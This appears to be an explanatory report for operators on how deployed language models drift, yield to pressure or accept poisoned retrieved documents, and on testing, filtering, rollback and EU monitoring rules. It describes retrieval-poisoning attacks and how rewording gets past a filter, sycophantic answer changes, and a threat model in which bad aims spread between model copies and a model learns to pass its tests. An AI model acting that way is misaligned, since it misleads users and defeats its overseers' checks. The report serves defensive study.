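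Models often change their answers without new information. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, and asserting something false changed 15 to 34 percent.

To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure, Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, wrote four versions of each of 36 scenarios. In one scenario, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The versions include relevant evidence, pressure from someone with a stake in the answer, both, or neither. Where evidence or pressure is absent, a similar but uninformative or neutral message takes its place. The model reports a probability, chooses a position and recommends an action, and the researchers analyze the three separately. For probabilities, when evidence and pressure both favor the claim,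 the two effects are:

evidence effect = ½ [(*Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₀) + (*Y*₁₁ − *Y*₀₁)]

pressure effect = ½ [(*Y*₀₁ − *Y*₀₀) + (*Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀)]

*Y* is the average probability the model reports. The first subscript is 1 if the scenario includes the evidence, and the second is 1 if it includes the pressure. Suppose a model reports 40 percent with neither, 70 with evidence alone, 55 with pressure alone and 80 with both. The evidence effect is 27.5 points and the pressure effect is 12.5. Ideally, the pressure effect would be near zero and the evidence effect would be about as large as the evidence justifies.

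A negative pressure effect is also a fault, because it means the pressure is still influencing the model's answer. Guo and Cui found that instructions to resist pressure sometimes made a model move in the direction opposite to the pressure. Broad differences between their models, which had 8 to 12 billion parameters, also depended on the control messages, the sampling settings and the response format, so an operator should run this comparison on the product as customers use it.

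Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, proposed a simpler measure for the related problem of tracking a user's changing opinions. Their Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model updates, minus the share of sessions without evidence in which it updates. A model that always updates or never updates scores 0. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42, although GPT-4o tracked genuine changes of opinion more accurately. These models are old, but a tester could apply the same subtraction to a model's own beliefs, though the index doesn't check whether an update was the right size.

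### What happens when training makes a model harder to push?

Training a model to resist unwarranted changes to its answers can also stop it from accepting corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects in four small open-weight models. When a model answered a question correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. Before extra training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5 percent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong ones after reading the note.

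The researchers then trained some copies of each model only to resist pressure, and others to both resist pressure and accept evidence. The table shows the change for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Resist pressure only: gives up correct answers | Resist pressure only: accepts corrections | Both goals: gives up correct answers | Both goals: accepts corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
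| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and works | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model to resist pressure made it much worse at accepting true information. Across the four models and four sets of questions, this training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 cases, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at accepting evidence. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but in 7 of the 16 cases it still failed to improve both.

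These results probably understate the difficulty, because the notes always supported the right answer. A model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on accepting corrections, but it would also have believed every forged note.

An operator can also try to stabilize an agent's answers without retraining it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. The agent can then compare the reply with this record, and an auditor can use the record to check whether new evidence came before the agent changed its answer.

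### How much does a retrieval filter protect?

Operators can remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a three-layer filter against planted passages like those of Zou and colleagues. The first layer converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, groups similar ones, and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages that open by repeating the question, a common trick for getting a planted passage retrieved. The third uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts that model's existing beliefs.

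The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on 100 questions from each collection. The filtered results use the two cheaper layers, which the researchers recommend as the default, with the third used only when those two disagree.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer given, no filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Planted answer given, with filter | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answer, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
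| Correct answer, attack without filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answer, attack with filter | 74% | 58% | 76% |

This is a large improvement, but most of it came from the second layer, which an attacker can get past by rewording the question. With reworded passages on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against the first two layers. Running the third layer on every passage reduced the success rate to 15 percent and raised accuracy from 43 to 61 percent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question. The filter also needs a fairly long list of passages. When the system retrieved only five, grouping was unreliable and the attack succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

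The filter also removes true information. In the test with reworded passages, the first layer removed an average of 17 of the 50 retrieved passages. About half of the five planted passages survived, so roughly 15 of those removed were genuine, or a third of all the genuine passages. Many were probably irrelevant to the question, so the loss of useful information may be much smaller. The accuracy figures in the table don't show how much useful information was lost, because they combine the harm from genuine passages the filter removed with the harm from planted ones it missed.

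Recent events are the hardest case. On 10 questions about events after the model's training, the third layer had no basis for a judgment, so it let everything through, including all 50 genuine passages. The first two layers caught all 30 planted ones. But only the first layer could catch a reworded false report of a recent event, and it might also discard a genuine recall notice because it looks unlike everything else in the folder.

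Other filters may work as well. When Bin Munir and colleagues adjusted the settings of two earlier filters, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, their own was not clearly better at stopping attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Source records, expiry dates and outside confirmation

A source record states where a document came from, when it arrived and who could edit it. The system should create this record from the file's actual origin, because an attacker can write any name in the text. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when the user said they believed it. Ma and colleagues found that their models accepted a correct note less often when it appeared as the user's own opinion. Because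 models respond to such labels, accurate ones could help and forged ones could do harm. Neither experiment tested system-verified records, so the evidence for this safeguard is indirect.

Each stored memory needs a record of its source and a review date. Myakala and colleagues found that retrieving earlier sessions helped models follow users' genuine changes of opinion but barely reduced drift. An old statement alone isn't enough to tell whether it is still true. If a kind of fact has a 2 percent chance of becoming outdated each month, the chance that it is still correct after *n* months is 0.98*ⁿ*, or 78 percent after a year. An operator who wants that chance to stay at or above 95 percent should review such facts every two months. The operator should check each fact instead of deleting it automatically, because a customer's penicillin allergy may still matter ten years later. The automatic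 filter that Dabas and colleagues tested also discarded many relevant memories.

The last safeguard is to confirm a fact through a separate channel before taking an irreversible action. In the earlier example, a forged notice had a 12.6 percent chance of changing an action. If an independent check misses 5 percent of forgeries, the chance of a harmful action falls to 0.126 × 0.05, or about 0.6 percent. The check must be independent because a second model that reads the same folder may accept the same forgery, and a phone number printed in the notice may belong to the forger.

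What the system should do while it waits depends on which mistake is worse. The payment agent should hold the invoice, because a late payment costs less than a fraudulent one. The pharmacy assistant should stop selling the tablet, because poisoning a customer is worse than losing a few sales, but it shouldn't destroy its stock until the manufacturer confirms the recall. These precautions let a system respond to true information immediately while limiting the harm from a false claim.

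### What should trigger a new test?

An operator can't run a full set of tests for every new document, but can when the system gains a new way of acquiring beliefs or when the field it is used in changes suddenly. The triggers below are a synthesis of the experiments and proposals described so far, not a published standard.

| Trigger | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A new document source or search tool | The same tasks with and without the source, including some with forged documents |
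| A fine-tuning run, weight edit or new model version | Old and new weights on factual questions, action tasks and unrelated open-ended prompts |
| A memory feature, or a change in what it stores | Sessions with real memories, neutral memories and none |
| A major event in the system's field, such as a recall or a new law | Tasks that depend on the event, before and after reports of it arrive |
| A change to another system that supplies inputs | The whole chain, including the parts nobody changed |
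| No known change | A short, fixed set of questions and tasks every day |

The daily test is necessary because a supplier may change a product without telling its customers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) recorded chatbots' answers to the same political questions every day. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 instead of January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. When Mistral's chat interface changed, its answers changed too and stayed different for the rest of the month. Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. A customer who tested only after announced updates could have missed all three changes.

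### One change, from trigger to rollback

The following procedure is also a synthesis. Its parts have some evidence behind them, but the combination does not.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to connect its assistant to a wholesaler's feed of safety notices. Adding this source triggers a new test. The manager saves a copy of the current document folder, memory and settings, then writes down how the assistant's behavior should change. The assistant should stop selling a tablet after a genuine recall, and should never return or destroy stock without confirmation from the manufacturer.

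The manager then runs the same customer questions and stock orders with a genuine notice, a forged one, a notice that a recall has ended, and an unrelated notice of similar length. The chain decides beforehand to accept at most a 2 percent chance that a forged notice leads to an irreversible action. About 150 varied runs with forged notices and no failures would support that limit with 95 percent confidence, since a system that failed 2 percent of the time would pass all 150 only about 5 percent of the time. The manager also counts how often the assistant ignores genuine recalls, because an assistant that ignored every notice would pass the forged-notice test.

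The assistant passes, and the chain connects the feed in ten shops. Two weeks later, the daily test shows that the assistant has stopped recommending a common blood-pressure tablet. The log of its context contains a recall notice from the new feed. When the manager replays the sessions without the notice, the assistant recommends the tablet again. The manager calls the manufacturer on a number already on file. If the manufacturer confirms the recall, the change was justified, and the new advice becomes the standard for later tests.

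If the manufacturer knows of no recall, the manager disconnects the feed and restores the saved folder, keeping any genuine notices that arrived from other sources. The manager also uses source records to find and delete stored memories and summaries that came from the forged notice. The chain cancels any pending returns and repeats the tests to check that the model gives its old advice again. If the chain had fine-tuned the model on the feed, it would also have to restore the old weights.

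Removing the forged notice is safer than leaving it in place and adding a correction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that models tend to change an answer when its support is withdrawn, even if the answer is still justified. An assistant that reads a retraction might therefore abandon good advice that never depended on the notice.

### Do risk reports cover what happens after release?

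AI companies publish risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's dangers and how the company tested for them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these documents rely too heavily on tests done before release. A model could start with mostly harmless aims and develop dangerous ones only in rare situations during deployment, such as an unusually ambitious task. Those aims could then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or web pages. A model that acquires bad aims during deployment has nothing to hide in its earlier audits, so it might become dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model that has had bad aims since training and must hide them through most of its audits.

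Redwood Research considers this unlikely with the models it discusses, because they are unreliable and poor at secret long-term planning. Its main real example is the period when Grok often called itself MechaHitler. The case fits the concern about spread. But given xAI's account of the surname search, a false belief Grok held about itself may explain the behavior just as well as a changed aim. A risk report would need to cover both false beliefs and changed aims, since they can spread through the same channels.

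Of the reports that Redwood Research compared, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic argued that the model wasn't careful or strategic enough to spread bad aims for long without someone noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects that argument to fail as models improve, and criticizes Anthropic for leaving the subject out of its overall risk assessment. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 system card, xAI's Grok 4.1 model card, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card and Meta's Muse Spark report did not discuss it, though Google DeepMind had acknowledged a related problem, "goal drift", in a separate paper, and Meta did give an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. The comparison doesn't cover the newer models that companies have released since.

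Drift toward bad aims may not be inevitable. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the idea that repeated changes will eventually misalign any system, even if developers keep removing the copies that fail a fixed set of tests. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, drift slowed over time because the agents that changed fastest were caught and replaced first. The amount of misalignment that built up before drift slowed depended heavily on the number of stable agents at the start. They conclude that the idea is probably false for current language model agents but might hold for more capable ones.

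The problem is harder if the weights keep changing during use. In an essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. Testing it more often may not solve this, because it could learn from the tests how to pass them. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may change from its tested state, retesting it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. It also suggests separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep the system safe, and replacing one-time approval with continuous monitoring. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

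The January 2026 essay describes continual learning in the most advanced models as still fairly distant. Cursor's five-hour update cycle for Composer already comes close to continual learning for one coding product, although Cursor still trains and releases separate checkpoints.

### What does EU law require after release?

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants and some medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the main requirements to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

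Article 72 of the act covers monitoring after release. Its original text (European Union, 2024) requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, and the European Commission has to publish guidance and a template for it by September 2, 2027. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the article as applicable since August 2, 2026 for some systems in regulated products. But the requirements those systems must comply with don't apply until 2028, so it is unclear what the monitoring has to check until then.

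A provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned for and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

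A changed document collection could therefore be a substantial modification, but not automatically. Schnurr lists new data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risks. In one of his examples, a retailer gives its hiring system attendance records and performance reviews, adds video analysis, and starts using it for promotions. Together, these changes probably count as a substantial modification, whereas adding this month's notices to a collection probably doesn't if the first assessment accounted for that growth. If a forged notice arrived through an approved feed, it would be hard to say that the provider had modified the system, so monitoring is more likely to catch the forgery than a new assessment. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

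The legal test can also miss an update's effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the ratings to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives ratings unlike those it was tested on, and it may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.
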